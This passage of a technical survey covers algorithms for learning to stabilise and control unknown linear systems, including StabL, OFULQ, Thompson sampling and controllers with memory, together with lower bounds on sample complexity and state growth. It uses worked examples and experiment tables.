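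The earlier optimistic algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári also started without a stabilising controller, but its bound multiplies √T by an exponential factor. Chen and Hazan gave the first efficient algorithm for the problem. Their bound separates the exponential term from the T^(2/3) term, but the factor multiplying T^(2/3) is polynomial in a quantity that depends on β^q, so it can also grow exponentially when a few inputs drive a long chain of states.

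### Choosing between them

| Method | What the designer must know | Noise in the theory | Steps needed | Size of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mårtensson's search | some fixed gain works | none | finite, with no bound in advance | no bound in advance |
| Random feedback, Faradonbeh and colleagues | the system is stabilisable, and how long each trial must last | independent, fairly heavy tails allowed | bound depends on unknown constants | can grow exponentially, not analysed |
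| Large pulses, Chen and Hazan | the system is controllable, q, and bounds on the system | any disturbance of at most 1 | d(q + 1), then a decay phase | explicit bound, exponential in 𝓛 |

The large-pulse method has the most complete guarantee but is the least usable. It identifies the system in very few steps, but it may require inputs as large as 10¹⁶ units, which an actuator built to deliver 10 cannot produce, and no real plant stays linear over such a range. Random feedback is easier to try on a small system that grows slowly, provided that someone watches the state and chooses the variance of the gains carefully. When an engineer can list the plausible systems, the short list of gains proposed by Fu and Barmish seems safer, because each gain is designed to stabilise at least some of those systems, whereas a random gain may not stabilise any.

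## Exploring and controlling at the same time: the StabL algorithm

Random gains and large pulses identify the system without regard to the control cost. A learner can instead try to keep the cost low from the first step while gathering the data it needs. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári used optimism to do this in 2011. Their method, OFULQ, needs no stabilising controller to start with, but in simulations the state often becomes very large before the method finds one. StabL, the algorithm of Lale and colleagues, also uses optimism, but it adds random inputs in the early steps and limits how often the gain may change.

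### Optimism in the linear quadratic regulator

At each update, OFULQ computes the least-squares estimate and its confidence ellipsoid. It then searches the ellipsoid for the model with the lowest optimal cost and applies that model's optimal gain.

The scalar system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 shows how this leads to exploration. A certainty-equivalent learner can get stuck there at the gain −0.3, because every model with a − 0.3b = 0.9 fits its data. An optimistic learner with the same data picks the model with the lowest optimal cost. With Q = R = 1 and noise of variance 1, this is a = 0 and b = −3, which has a cost of 1 per step. A system with a = 0 needs no input, since its state is just the latest disturbance, so the optimistic gain is zero. This gain destabilises the true system, whose state now grows by a factor of 1.2 a step, and the growth soon rules out a = 0. The new data give a ≈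 1.2, and the old data then give b ≈ 1, which frees the learner from the poor gain.

The √T regret of OFULQ follows from a bound on its prediction errors. If the true system lies in the ellipsoid, the cost that the optimistic model predicts is no higher than the true optimum. Apart from noise and the cost of changing gains, any excess over the optimum must then come from errors in predicting the next state. Let e(t) be the size of the model's prediction error at step t. A large error can occur only in a direction that the data barely cover, and the step itself adds data in that direction. As long as the state stays bounded, the sum of e(t)² over T steps therefore grows only as a power of log T. The extra cost of a step is proportional to e(t), and T numbers whose squares add up to s have a sum of at most √(Ts). The total extra cost is thus of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

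The weak point is the condition that the state stays bounded. Without a stabilising controller, the best available limit on the state grows exponentially with the dimensions, and the bound becomes (n + d)^(n+d) √T. With three states and three inputs, the factor multiplying √T is 46,656. Ibrahimi, Javanmard and Van Roy pointed out this exponential growth in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for High Dimensional Linear Quadratic Systems* (2013), two years after the original result.

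### Why optimism explores too little at first

Suppose an optimistic learner starts on the same scalar system with no data, and knows only that neither coefficient exceeds 3 in size. The lowest-cost models have a = 0, so the learner applies no input. From the growing state it soon learns that a is about 1.2, but without inputs it learns nothing about b. The cost of control falls as b grows in size, so at the next update b = 3 and b = −3 tie as the lowest-cost plausible models. If the learner picks b = 3, its gain is −0.36 and the true factor is 0.84. If it picks b = −3, its gain is 0.36 and the state grows by a factor of 1.56 a step until the next update.

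With random inputs of variance 2 from the start, eight steps would have been enough to estimate b to within about 0.25. That would have determined the sign of b before the learner chose its first real gain.

Larger systems may need several such updates. While the gain is fixed, the recorded states and inputs vary in at most n directions. Each change of gain adds new directions, but these may not be the ones that matter for stability, because an optimistic learner chooses the gain for its low predicted cost. Lale and colleagues observed this on the Boeing 747 model, where OFULQ did not regulate the system effectively until its third update. They argue that the problem is peculiar to control because an unstable mode keeps growing while the learner neglects it, unlike a neglected option in a board game or a simple choice between options, which does no harm in the meantime.

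### The algorithm step by step

StabL takes as inputs the cost matrices, the scale of the noise, and limits on κ, γ and the overall size of A and B. At each step it does the following:

1. If det V has more than doubled since the last update, and more than H₀ steps have passed, it computes a new estimate and ellipsoid. It picks the lowest-cost model in the ellipsoid that also respects the given limits, and computes that model's optimal gain K. Otherwise it keeps the current K.
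2. During the first T_w steps, it applies u = Kx + ν, where ν is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise, equally strong in every input. After that, it applies u = Kx.
3. It records the next state and adds the latest state and input to V.

The variance of ν is 2κ²σ², where σ² is the variance of the system's own noise. It must be this large because feedback copies each disturbance from the state into the input, up to κ times as strongly, so the two vary together. With this choice, any unit-length combination of state and input has a variance of at least σ²/2 at each step, whatever gain the learner uses. The noise therefore produces persistent excitation even in systems that are not controllable.

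T_w must be long enough for the estimate to enter the stabilising neighbourhood. The guaranteed radius of that neighbourhood shrinks as 1/D⁵, where D is the limit on the Riccati solution, so T_w grows as D¹⁰. Lale and colleagues suggest that a user who knows nothing about the system start with conservative limits and adjust them if the state grows. But making the limit on κ more conservative, by raising it from 2 to 4, multiplies D by 13.6 and T_w by about 200 billion. In their experiments, they simply set T_w to between 20 and 55 steps.

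After T_w the added noise stops, and optimism alone does the remaining exploration, whereas certainty equivalence needs added noise for the whole run.

The det V condition prevents updates that would change little. According to Bartos and colleagues, whose 2026 method uses the same two conditions, doubling the determinant gives n/2 bits of information about A and B when the noise is normally distributed. Which condition limits updates depends on how the state behaves. While the state in the scalar example grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, det V doubles about every two steps, so only H₀ prevents constant updating. Once a system with n + d = 6 is stable and well excited, det V grows roughly as the sixth power of time, so each update requires about 12% more data, or about 120 more steps at step 1,000.

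### Switching between stabilising gains

The minimum time H₀ is there because a sequence of stabilising gains can itself make the state blow up. Take a system with two states and two inputs in which B is the identity, so that the learner can produce any closed-loop matrix. Suppose that two of its gains produce these:

- M₁, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5)
- M₂, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5).

Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so either gain would stabilise the system if the learner kept it. If the learner instead alternates between the gains at every step, a state that starts at (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), then (9, 2.1), then (4.5, 19.1). M₁ moves the second coordinate into the first and amplifies it, and M₂ does the reverse, so each matrix amplifies what the other has just enlarged. The state grows by a factor of about 4.5 with every pair of steps, or about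 1,800 in ten steps.

Holding each gain for longer gives its transient growth time to die out. The table shows the factor by which each cycle eventually multiplies the state, where a cycle applies M₁ for a number of steps and then M₂ for the same number.

| Steps per gain | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.0015 |

Five steps is the minimum, although four is almost enough. Lale and colleagues warn that frequent changes can make the state grow linearly, but in this example it grows exponentially.

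StabL sets H₀ = (2/γ) log(2κ√2). The gains it learns after T_w satisfy the growth bound with κ√2 and γ/2, so over H₀ steps the initial state contributes at most

κ√2 (1 − γ/2)^H₀ ≤ κ√2 · 1/(2κ√2) = 1/2

of its size. Each gain therefore at least halves whatever its predecessor left behind, and the order of the gains no longer matters. For M₁ and M₂, which satisfy the definition with κ = 10 and γ = 0.39, the formula gives about 17 steps. That is more than three times what this pair needs, because the rule has to cover every sequence of gains with the same constants.

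Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári avoided the problem by assuming that each plausible model's optimal closed loop shrinks every state at every step, which rules out transient growth. M₁ violates this assumption because it can more than double a state in one step. Systems that change their own dynamics raise a related difficulty. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies learning in such systems but assumes an initial stabilising policy.

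### What the theorems guarantee

With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of V grows linearly with time during the first T_w steps, and every later gain stabilises the true system. The state then settles within another (n + d) log(n + d) periods of length H₀. After that, its size is at most proportional to κ²σ√n/γ, up to a factor that grows logarithmically.

Before that point, the only guarantee is that the state stays below a multiple of (n + d)^(n+d). The proof reuses an argument from 2011. In most steps, the optimistic model predicts the next state well, so the true state behaves like the model's state, which the gain stabilises by design. Bad predictions can occur only in directions that the data barely cover, and at most n + d times, because each one adds data in the direction that lacked it. But at each of these steps, a wrong gain can make the state grow by some factor, and these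 factors multiply together.

T_w nevertheless stays polynomial in the dimensions, because the width of the confidence ellipsoid depends on the state's size only through its logarithm, and the logarithm of (n + d)^(n+d) is (n + d) log(n + d).

Lale and colleagues describe their regret bound as an exponential improvement over earlier methods. In outline, the two bounds are

OFULQ: (n + d)^(n+d) √T
StabL: (n + d)^(n+d) T_w + poly(n, d) √(T − T_w).

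The exponential factor now multiplies T_w, which does not grow with the length of the run, so StabL improves the part of the regret that grows with T but not the start-up term. If n + d = 6 and T_w = 35, as in two of the experiments, and every other factor is set to 1, StabL's bound falls below OFULQ's after about 1,200 steps. Its √T term overtakes the start-up term, which is about 1.6 million, only after 2.7 trillion steps.

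This outline understates the start-up cost. Costs are quadratic, so a state of size (n + d)^(n+d) incurs a cost of the square of that in a single step. One term in the detailed proof is of order (n + d)^((H₀+2)(n+d)+2), so its exponent also grows with H₀. For n + d = 6 and H₀ = 10, that is about 4 × 10⁵⁷. A sharper analysis could surely lower this figure, but Chen and Hazan's lower bound does not show by how much, because it covers only deterministic algorithms and StabL adds random noise.

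StabL extends the theory by achieving √T regret in every stabilisable system. Earlier methods that started without a stabilising controller had guarantees only for controllable systems or for even narrower classes.

### The experiments

Lale and colleagues compared StabL with OFULQ and with two versions of certainty equivalence, one with constant added noise and one with noise that weakens over time. No learner started with a stabilising controller. Each ran 200 times for 200 steps from a state of zero, with noise of variance 1.

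One test system is Recht's three-state cooling model, with the states weighted ten times as heavily as the inputs. Another is the Boeing 747 in level flight at 40,000 feet, with four states and two inputs, the elevator angle and the thrust. A third, with eigenvalues −2, 0.9 and 0.5, is stabilisable but not controllable, because the inputs cannot affect the 0.5 mode, which decays by itself. Without control, the −2 mode doubles in size and changes sign at every step. The table gives average regret, with the average of each run's largest state in brackets.

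| Learner | Cooling model | Boeing 747 | Uncontrollable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| StabL | 15,500 (13.5) | 13,400 (33.8) | 1.7 million (302) |
| OFULQ | 62 billion (9,590) | 147 million (1,620) | 5.2 trillion (439,000) |
| Certainty equivalence, constant noise | 37 billion (3,330) | 47,900 (49.7) | blew up, no figure given |
| Certainty equivalence, weakening noise | 46,300 (20.4) | 29,300 (46.0) | 15.6 million (1,370) |

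StabL had the lowest average in every column, and also on a fourth system, a drone moving in a plane. It beat the best alternative, certainty equivalence with weakening noise, by much less than it beat OFULQ. That alternative had about three times StabL's regret on the cooling model and twice StabL's regret on the Boeing, and its largest states were about 1.5 times as large. The difference was close to tenfold only on the uncontrollable system.

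OFULQ's averages come mostly from its bad runs. In the best half of its runs on the Boeing, its regret averaged 8,900, which is better than either version of certainty equivalence and not far above StabL's 5,300. Optimism alone often works well but occasionally fails catastrophically. The early noise prevents most of these failures, with only a modest increase in regret at first. On the Boeing, StabL's regret was higher than OFULQ's in the first steps but much lower later.

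The aircraft model in the Boeing experiment is just barely stable without any control, because the spectral radius of the printed matrix is about 0.993. The experiment is therefore not really a test of stabilisation, and the large states under OFULQ must come from the learner's own gains. A user who knew that the model was stable could have started from the zero gain.

The uncontrollable system is the harshest test because of its −2 mode, which grows by a factor of 256 in eight steps. StabL updated its gain on this system after eight steps at the earliest. Most of StabL's regret probably built up during this first period. If so, choosing better gains later could not have reduced it by much.

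Two features of the set-up make all the learners look better than they would in practice. First, Lale and colleagues tuned every learner's parameters separately for each system and reported the best results. For example, StabL's T_w was 35 steps on the cooling model and 20 on the uncontrollable system, and H₀ and the added noise also differed. The comparison is fair in that every learner was treated the same way, but someone with only a single trajectory cannot rerun the system to find good settings. Second, the learners used the true estimation error as the radius of the confidence set, which a real learner cannot know. Lale and colleagues say this makes a negligible difference.

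In practice, the minimum time H₀ probably also helps by making the first real gain reliable. On the cooling model, the formula gives a little over two steps, because the optimal controller removes deviations almost at once, but the learner needs at least six steps to determine A and B. The best setting was 15, and after the first update at that step, the closed loop was always stable.

### Thompson sampling

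Optimism is computationally hard because finding the lowest-cost model in the ellipsoid is NP-hard in general. StabL's experiments used projected gradient descent, a local search that works well in small systems but may miss the best model in large ones. Thompson sampling avoids the search. At each update, the learner draws a model at random from a normal distribution around its estimate, with more spread in the directions where the data are sparse, and applies the optimal gain for that model.

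Abeille and Lazaric analysed this method for a fixed, unknown system in *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems* (2017) and obtained regret of order T^(2/3). They found that the learner has to draw new models often, because the regret bound relies on optimistic models and only some draws are optimistic, but that every change of gain adds regret. A year later, *Improved Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Linear Quadratic Control Problems* showed √T regret when the learner draws a new model at every step, but only for one-dimensional systems. Changing the gain that often is safe in one dimension, because a stable closed loop shrinks the state at every step, but with two states it could lead to the kind of growth that M₁ and M₂ produce.

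*Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Kargin, Lale and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to any number of states and inputs, without requiring an initial stabilising controller. Its algorithm, TSAC, adds the same early noise as StabL. It draws a new model at fixed intervals, whose length is given by the same formula as H₀.

The main difficulty was to show that enough of the draws are optimistic. In several dimensions, the optimistic models form a complicated set, because a change that lowers the cost in one direction can raise it in another. But once the ellipsoid is small, the part of the set's boundary inside it is nearly flat. The true system lies on this boundary. In the worst case, the estimate is one standard deviation from the boundary on the non-optimistic side, and a normal draw lands on the optimistic side with a probability of about 16%. Kargin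 and colleagues prove that, in the long run, at least this share of the draws is optimistic.

The argument requires the cost to change in every direction. This condition fails if the optimal closed-loop matrix is singular, meaning that it sends some nonzero state to zero. When every input has a cost, this happens exactly when A is singular. The coupled system of Tsiamis and colleagues is an example, since its second state is the previous input plus noise. For such systems, TSAC needs an early phase of slightly more than √T steps, and the factor (n + d)^(n+d) multiplies √T again. In all other systems, the factor multiplying √T is polynomial. It is not known whether Thompson sampling can achieve a polynomial factor in every system. TSAC has the same limit on the state before stabilisation as StabL.

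Kargin and colleagues tested TSAC on the Boeing model, again in 200 runs of 200 steps.

| Learner | Average regret | Average regret, best 90% of runs | Average largest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| StabL | 13,400 | 9,600 | 33.8 |
| TSAC | 45.8 million | 94,900 | 1,230 |
| OFULQ | 147 million | 989,000 | 1,620 |
| Thompson sampling, Abeille and Lazaric | 563 billion | 5.3 million | 62,600 |

They call TSAC the best-performing computationally efficient algorithm in this test. That holds among the four learners in the table, but the test did not include certainty equivalence, which takes just as little computation. With weakening noise, certainty equivalence had an average regret of 29,300 in the StabL experiments on the same system, far below TSAC's. TSAC has the stronger guarantee, since certainty equivalence has no √T theorem without a stabilising controller, but the simulations give no reason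 to prefer TSAC.

A scalar example suggests why random draws lead to worse failures than optimism. Suppose the learner knows that a = 1.2 and has estimated b as 0.3, with a standard error of 0.5, while the true value is 1. An optimistic learner that considers values within two standard errors picks b = 1.3, which gives the input its strongest effect. The resulting gain is −0.68 and the true closed-loop factor is 0.52. Thompson sampling draws a negative b with a probability of 27%. If it draws −0.3, the gain is 1.6 and the true factor is 2.8, so the state grows about 60-fold in four steps. When b is small, the gain is large, and the state grows quickly if the sign of b is wrong. Optimism avoids such models because their predicted cost is high. TSAC rejects any draw that violates the limit on κ, which helps only if the user knows a tight limit.

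Newer optimistic methods have also removed much of the computational advantage of Thompson sampling. Abeille and Lazaric themselves found an efficient way to compute optimistic gains in 2020, though it requires an initial stabilising controller and an accurate model. Bartos and colleagues compared their own method with others, including Thompson sampling, and found that all had comparable regret, with theirs having the lowest median. Its updates took about as long as those of Thompson sampling and a tenth as long as those of the older optimistic methods. It also needs only a fixed accuracy from the initial model, whereas the method of Cohen and colleagues needs a starting error that shrinks as 1/√T, so longer runs require better models. The initial model must still be accurate enough to yield a stabilising gain. A learner without such a model would first need a warm-up, for which Bartos and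 colleagues suggest the random feedback of Faradonbeh and colleagues.

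## When no algorithm can stabilise cheaply

The guarantees for StabL and for Chen and Hazan's large-pulse method allow the state to become exponentially large before the learner finds a stabilising gain. Sharper proofs could improve some of these guarantees, but only up to the limits set by lower bounds. A lower bound is a theorem that every algorithm performs badly on some system. For unknown linear systems, Chen and Hazan's lower bound concerns how large the state becomes within a few steps. Later ones concern how many steps the learner has to observe, and one of these holds even for systems whose state never grows exponentially.

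### Growth in unseen directions

Chen and Hazan use a noiseless system in which each state coordinate has its own input, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t). The entries of A are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance 40/n. Anyone who knew A could bring the state to zero in one step by applying u(t) = −Ax(t). The learner is allowed to know that B is the identity and to use inputs of any size.

It still fails, because it learns how A acts on a direction only after the state has left that direction. Suppose the state starts at (1, 0, …, 0). The learner has to choose its first input without knowing the first column of A, a random vector of length about 6.3. By the time it observes that column, the state points in another direction. Since the entries of A are independent and normal, A has the same distribution in every direction, and its effect on the directions already seen gives no information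 about the others.

The proof assumes, in the learner's favour, that each step reveals the effect of A on both the current state and the current input. After n/8 steps, the learner still knows A on at most a quarter of all directions. A maps any part of the state outside those directions to a new random vector, which the learner could not have cancelled, and most of that vector again lies in unseen directions. Chen and Hazan prove that, with high probability, the squared size of the unseen part at least doubles at every step, so it reaches at least 2^(n/8−1) by step n/8. For an 800-dimensional state, this bound is about 6 × 10²⁹ at step 100.

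Doubling is a cautious estimate, because the squared size typically grows about 30-fold a step while at least three quarters of the directions are unseen. At that rate, in a system with only 80 states, the size itself would exceed 4 million in nine steps.

The theorem also applies to learners that add noise to their inputs, such as StabL. A randomised algorithm is equivalent to choosing a deterministic algorithm at random. Each deterministic algorithm fails on almost every draw of A, so the randomised algorithm also fails on some A. A variant of the theorem with better constants applies only to deterministic algorithms.

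In this example, 800 steps without noise are generally enough to compute all of A for 800 states, but the state passes 10¹⁴ within the first hundred. The lower bound on regret is 2^(Ω(𝓛)) and Chen and Hazan's upper bound is 2^(O(𝓛 log 𝓛)), where 𝓛 is their measure of system size, so the exponents differ by little more than a logarithmic factor. Chen and Hazan leave open whether a learner could match the upper bound without exponentially large inputs.

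Almost every system in this random family is hard, but the family is unusual in having so many unstable modes. For large n the eigenvalues of A spread evenly over a disc of radius 6.3, so about 780 of the 800 modes are unstable. The difficulty doesn't depend on such fast growth. If the variance were 2/n, the fastest mode would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 a step, but the squared size of the unseen part would still typically grow by half at each step. Half of the modes would still be unstable, though. When only a few modes are unstable, a learner can often limit the growth by learning just those.

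### A sign at the end of a chain

Tsiamis and colleagues asked how many steps a learner needs, whatever happens to the state in the meantime. They consider only systems where A has spectral radius at most 1, so the state cannot grow exponentially even without control. The learner may explore in any way that keeps the average input energy, the mean of ‖u‖², at or below σ_u², and must then return one gain K.

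Their hard example is a pair of systems that differ in one sign:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) ± μ x₂(t) + w(t)
x₂(t+1) = μ x₃(t)
…
xₙ(t+1) = μ u(t).

The coupling μ lies between 0 and 1, and noise of variance 1 enters only the first state. Each of the n links multiplies the input by μ, so

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) ± μⁿ u(t−n+1) + w(t).

With μ = 0.5 and ten states, an input of size 1 moves x₁ by about 0.001, and the noise moves it by about 1.

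No gain stabilises both systems. The closed-loop eigenvalues are the roots of p(z) = det(zI − A − BK). At z = 1, this polynomial equals −k₁μⁿ for the plus sign and k₁μⁿ for the minus sign, where k₁ is the gain on x₁. The polynomial is positive for large z, so if it is negative at 1, it has a root above 1, which is an unstable eigenvalue. So k₁ has to be negative for the plus sign and positive for the minus sign, and the learner has to determine which sign the system has.

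To bound the number of steps, Tsiamis and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well a record can distinguish the two systems. A learner that succeeds on each with probability 1 − δ needs a divergence of at least log(1/(3δ)). In this pair each step adds at most 2μ²ⁿσ_u², whatever inputs the learner chooses. For the general class with controllability index q, the theorem requires

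N σ_u² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2q−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ)),

where N is the number of observed steps. In the chain q equals n, because an input needs n steps to reach the last state.

For μ = 0.5, q = 10, δ = 0.05 and σ_u² = 1, the lower bound is about 249,000 steps. A simple test, which correlates changes in x₁ with the input ten steps earlier, gets the sign right 95% of the time after about 2.8 million steps. Each extra link quadruples both figures. At q = 20 the lower bound is 260 billion steps, or more than eight years at a thousand steps a second.

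Meanwhile the state stays moderate. Without feedback, x₁ is a random walk whose typical size after 249,000 steps is about 500. The difficulty here is the number of samples needed, whereas in Chen and Hazan's example few samples suffice but the state explodes.

The bound depends heavily on the limit on input energy. Making the inputs ten times as large cuts the required number of steps by a factor of 100. A single pulse of 10,000 would move x₁ by about 10, revealing the sign as soon as the pulse reached x₁. The bound depends just as much on the absence of noise along the chain. If noise of variance 1 entered every state, x₂ would vary enough without any input for the learner to see its effect on x₁ and determine the sign in about ten steps.

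### What the controllability index determines

Such bounds can be finite only if the class excludes systems that are almost uncontrollable. To exclude them, Tsiamis and colleagues rotate the coordinates into a staircase form, in which the inputs drive one group of states directly, that group drives the next, and so on for q groups. A system is μ-robustly coupled if the matrix for every link in this staircase has a smallest singular value of at least μ.

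Within this class, difficulty grows at most exponentially with q. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that applying random inputs, fitting a model by least squares and using a robust design like that of Dean and colleagues yields a stabilising gain once Nσ_u² exceeds a polynomial in (M/μ)^q, M, n and log(1/δ). Here M is an upper bound on the norms of A, B and the noise input matrix. The lower bound does not contain M, and nobody knows whether the dependence on M is necessary or a by-product of the proof. The best exponent is also unknown.

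If q grows only as log n, then (M/μ)^q is a power of n, and the class is easy, meaning its sample complexity is polynomial. Each further step adds at most d directions, so q is at least n/d. A long chain with a single input is therefore the extreme case, and extra actuators can shorten it. In the ten-state example, a second input that drives x₅ with strength μ would reach x₁ with strength μ⁵ instead of μ¹⁰, and the correlation test would need about 2,800 steps instead of 2.8 million.

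A large q does not by itself make a system hard. With μ = 1 the chain is a pure delay, so the input arrives late but at full strength. About a dozen steps with unit inputs would then be enough to determine the sign. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) draws the same distinction for identification. A small index guarantees polynomial sample complexity. When the index grows in proportion to n, the worst case can be exponential, although some subclasses may remain easy.

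### An exponential factor in front of √T

Chen and Hazan's exponential term is a start-up cost, which a sufficiently long run can absorb. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that an exponential factor can also multiply √T. For any policy, the worst expected regret in the class is, for long runs, at least

(1/(4√n)) · 2^((q−1)/2) · √T.

The factor multiplying √T is about 40 for 21 states with q = 20 and about 29,000 for 41 states with q = 40. This result allows noise in every state and limits the inputs only through their cost.

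Its system has two separate parts. One is a single state that equals the previous value of input 1 plus noise. The other is a chain of integrators driven by input 2, in which every state adds its neighbour's value to its own. Recht's moving mass is the two-state case of this chain.

The optimal controller keeps input 1 at zero because the single state needs no regulation. Data collected under this controller therefore never show whether input 1 also has a slight effect on the chain. Disturbances accumulate repeatedly along a long chain and make the control cost extremely high, so if input 1 had even a slight effect, using it would reduce that cost greatly. Finding out requires departing from the optimal gain, as in Simchowitz and Foster's lower bound.

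The distance between the two candidate systems shrinks to zero as T grows, so the bound applies even to a learner that knows the system almost exactly and already has a stabilising gain. The bound is consistent with Simchowitz and Foster's √(d²nT) rate, which is about 13√T for 41 states and two inputs, because that rate leaves out factors that depend on the Riccati solution P, and P can grow exponentially with q. Tsiamis and colleagues also found stable systems with the same problem. They show that for robustly coupled systems with noise in every state, the factor multiplying √T in the regret of Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm is at most exponential in q.

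One chain is hard to stabilise because weak couplings give the inputs too little effect on the state that matters, while the other is hard to regulate because accumulation gives them too much.

### Two nearly identical systems

The stabilisation bound of Tsiamis and colleagues relies on noise that enters only one state, and they left open whether a system with noise everywhere could be equally hard. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, proved that it can. Their pair is

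x₁(t+1) = r x₁(t) + v x₂(t) + b u(t) + w₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = v x₃(t) + w₂(t)
…
xₙ(t+1) = v u(t) + wₙ(t),

with r > 1 and 0 < v < (r−1)/2. One system has b = 0 and the other has b = m, a small positive number. Everything else is the same, and the learner may know it.

Take r = 2, v = 0.25 and ten states. When b = 0, the input reaches x₁ only through the chain, with a strength of about one millionth, and x₁ keeps doubling while the input is on its way. The gain has to make up for this. Zeng and colleagues show that a gain which gives the closed loop the eigenvalues p₁, …, pₙ must have

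k₁ = −(r − p₁)(r − p₂)…(r − pₙ) / vⁿ.

If the closed loop is stable, every factor is larger than r − 1 in absolute value, so |k₁| must exceed ((r−1)/v)ⁿ, which is about a million here.

Now apply such a gain to the other system, with m = 0.002. The direct path alone pushes x₁ back by more than 2,000 times its own value, so the state overshoots and grows. To prove this in general, Zeng and colleagues test the closed-loop polynomial at z = −1, where an eigenvalue leaves the stable region if the correction is too strong. A gain can stabilise both systems only if

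m < (2v/(r−1))ⁿ,

which is about 0.001 in the example. They set m to twice this limit. Two systems that one and the same controller can stabilise are called co-stabilisable, and this pair isn't, at least for static gains, although its parameters differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially with n.

Such a small difference is hard to see in the data. Each step adds at most m²σ_u²/(2σ_w²) to the divergence, where σ_w² is the noise variance, and the number of steps therefore has to satisfy

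N ≥ (σ_w²/(2σ_u²)) ((r−1)/(2v))^(2n) log(1/(3δ)).

With both variances equal to 1 and δ = 0.05, the learner in this example needs at least 995,000 steps. About 10,000 steps are enough to identify b in the usual sense, but only to within 0.01, which is too coarse to distinguish 0 from 0.002, as the learner must.

In simulations, Zeng and colleagues left only b unknown and computed certainty-equivalent gains. The record length needed for 90% of 200 runs to succeed grew exponentially with the number of states. They also explain how to extend the proof to a single input that drives n separate unstable modes whose eigenvalues lie in a fixed range.

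The limit on input energy is harder to justify for this pair than for a system that does not explode. With r = 2 and inputs of unit energy, the state would have roughly 300,000 digits after 995,000 steps. If the inputs could grow with the state, they would pass 500 after about nine doublings. The effect of b = 0.002 would then exceed the noise, and the learner could soon tell the systems apart. The final controller would also exceed the limit. When b = 0, noise of variance 1 in x₁ and a gain of a million produce inputs with a typical size of at least a million. Few actuators could stabilise such a plant, even with a perfect model. The theorem resolves the mathematical question about noise but has little bearing on plants that engineers could actually control.

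### Controllers with memory

The limit on m applies to a static gain, which uses only the present state. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, examine linear controllers with memory. These keep an internal state z of their own, with

z(t+1) = F z(t) + G x(t), u(t) = H z(t) + K x(t).

Memory can help when one controller has to stabilise two systems. It isn't needed for a single known system, because if any controller can stabilise that system, a static gain can too.

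The scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) shows how. Let b = 1, and suppose that a is either 1.5 or −1.5. A static gain must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first case and between 0.5 and 2.5 in the second, so no gain works for both. But a controller that uses only the previous state does:

u(t) = −0.75 x(t−1).

If a = 1.5, a state that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, 1.5, 1.125, 0.56, 0 and about −0.42, and continues to decay. If a = −1.5, the magnitudes are the same, but every second state has the opposite sign. The controller works because two steps without input multiply the state by a², which is 2.25 in both cases, so it can oppose the contribution of x(t−1) without knowing the sign of a.

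The table shows when a single linear controller can stabilise two unstable scalar systems. Applying the same stability test to a controller with one past state gives the entry 21.

| The two systems | Static gain | One past state | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same b, different a | a₁ and a₂ less than 2 apart | less than 4 apart | always |
| a = 1.2, b of the same sign | ratio of the b values below 11 | below 21 | always |
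| Same a, b and −b | never | never | never |

For any a above 1, the static limit on the ratio is (a+1)/(a−1). The results for unlimited memory prove that a controller exists but do not give the amount of memory it needs.

No amount of memory helps when the sign of b is unknown, and the polynomial argument from the chain explains why. With a linear controller, the closed-loop eigenvalues are the roots of

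p(z) = (z − a) D(z) − b N(z),

where the polynomials N and D describe the controller. At z = a only −bN(a) remains, so the two systems give values of opposite sign or both give zero. If a is at least 1, a stable closed loop needs p to be positive there, and at least one of the two systems is therefore unstable.

Both hard pairs reduce to these scalar cases. The pair of Tsiamis and colleagues is a delayed version of the system with b and −b, and Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier prove that no linear controller with memory stabilises both systems in the pair. They assume that the first state grows by a factor r > 1, but the polynomial argument also covers the original value of 1. The bound of 249,000 steps therefore also holds for a learner that may return a linear controller with memory.

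In the 2023 pair, the input pushes the unstable mode in the same direction in both systems, but much more strongly in one than in the other. This resembles the second row of the table, and here too a controller with enough memory stabilises both systems, so the proof of the 2023 sample bound does not apply to controllers with memory. Whether memory lowers the sample complexity for a whole class of systems remains open. In one experiment, with r = 1.2, v = 0.5 and two to five states, the largest difference in b that the computed controllers could handle fell exponentially with the number of states, even when they used the present state and two past ones. Those values lie outside the conditions of the theorem, but the result suggests that a fixed amount of memory will not remove the difficulty.

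Computing such controllers is also difficult. A common approach looks for one quadratic function that certifies stability for all the systems, and the robust design of Treven and colleagues imposes a condition of this type. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier report that adding memory never enlarges the set of systems this approach can handle. For a = 1.2 and b₁ = 1, the approach reached b₂ = 10.99, just below the static limit of 11.

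They propose a random search over controllers instead. In 20 trials with a = 1.2 and two values of b drawn between −1 and 11, the search succeeded 80% of the time with a static gain and 90% with two past states. In about 15% of such draws, the two values have opposite signs, which no linear controller can handle, so 90% is about the highest success rate to expect. The search takes longer than the policy gradient method they compared it with, which succeeded in at most 15% of these trials.

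All these impossibility results concern linear controllers. Fu and Barmish's switching rule is nonlinear, and without noise it handles both b = 1 and b = −1, in effect by learning the sign of b while it controls the system.

### Worst cases and typical plants

The lower bounds rest on different assumptions, so a plant may escape one and still be subject to another.

| Result | What grows exponentially | Noise | Inputs | Controller |
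|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hazan | size of the state within n/8 steps | none | unlimited | any |
| Tsiamis and colleagues, stabilisation | number of steps | in one state | limited average energy | one static gain after exploration |
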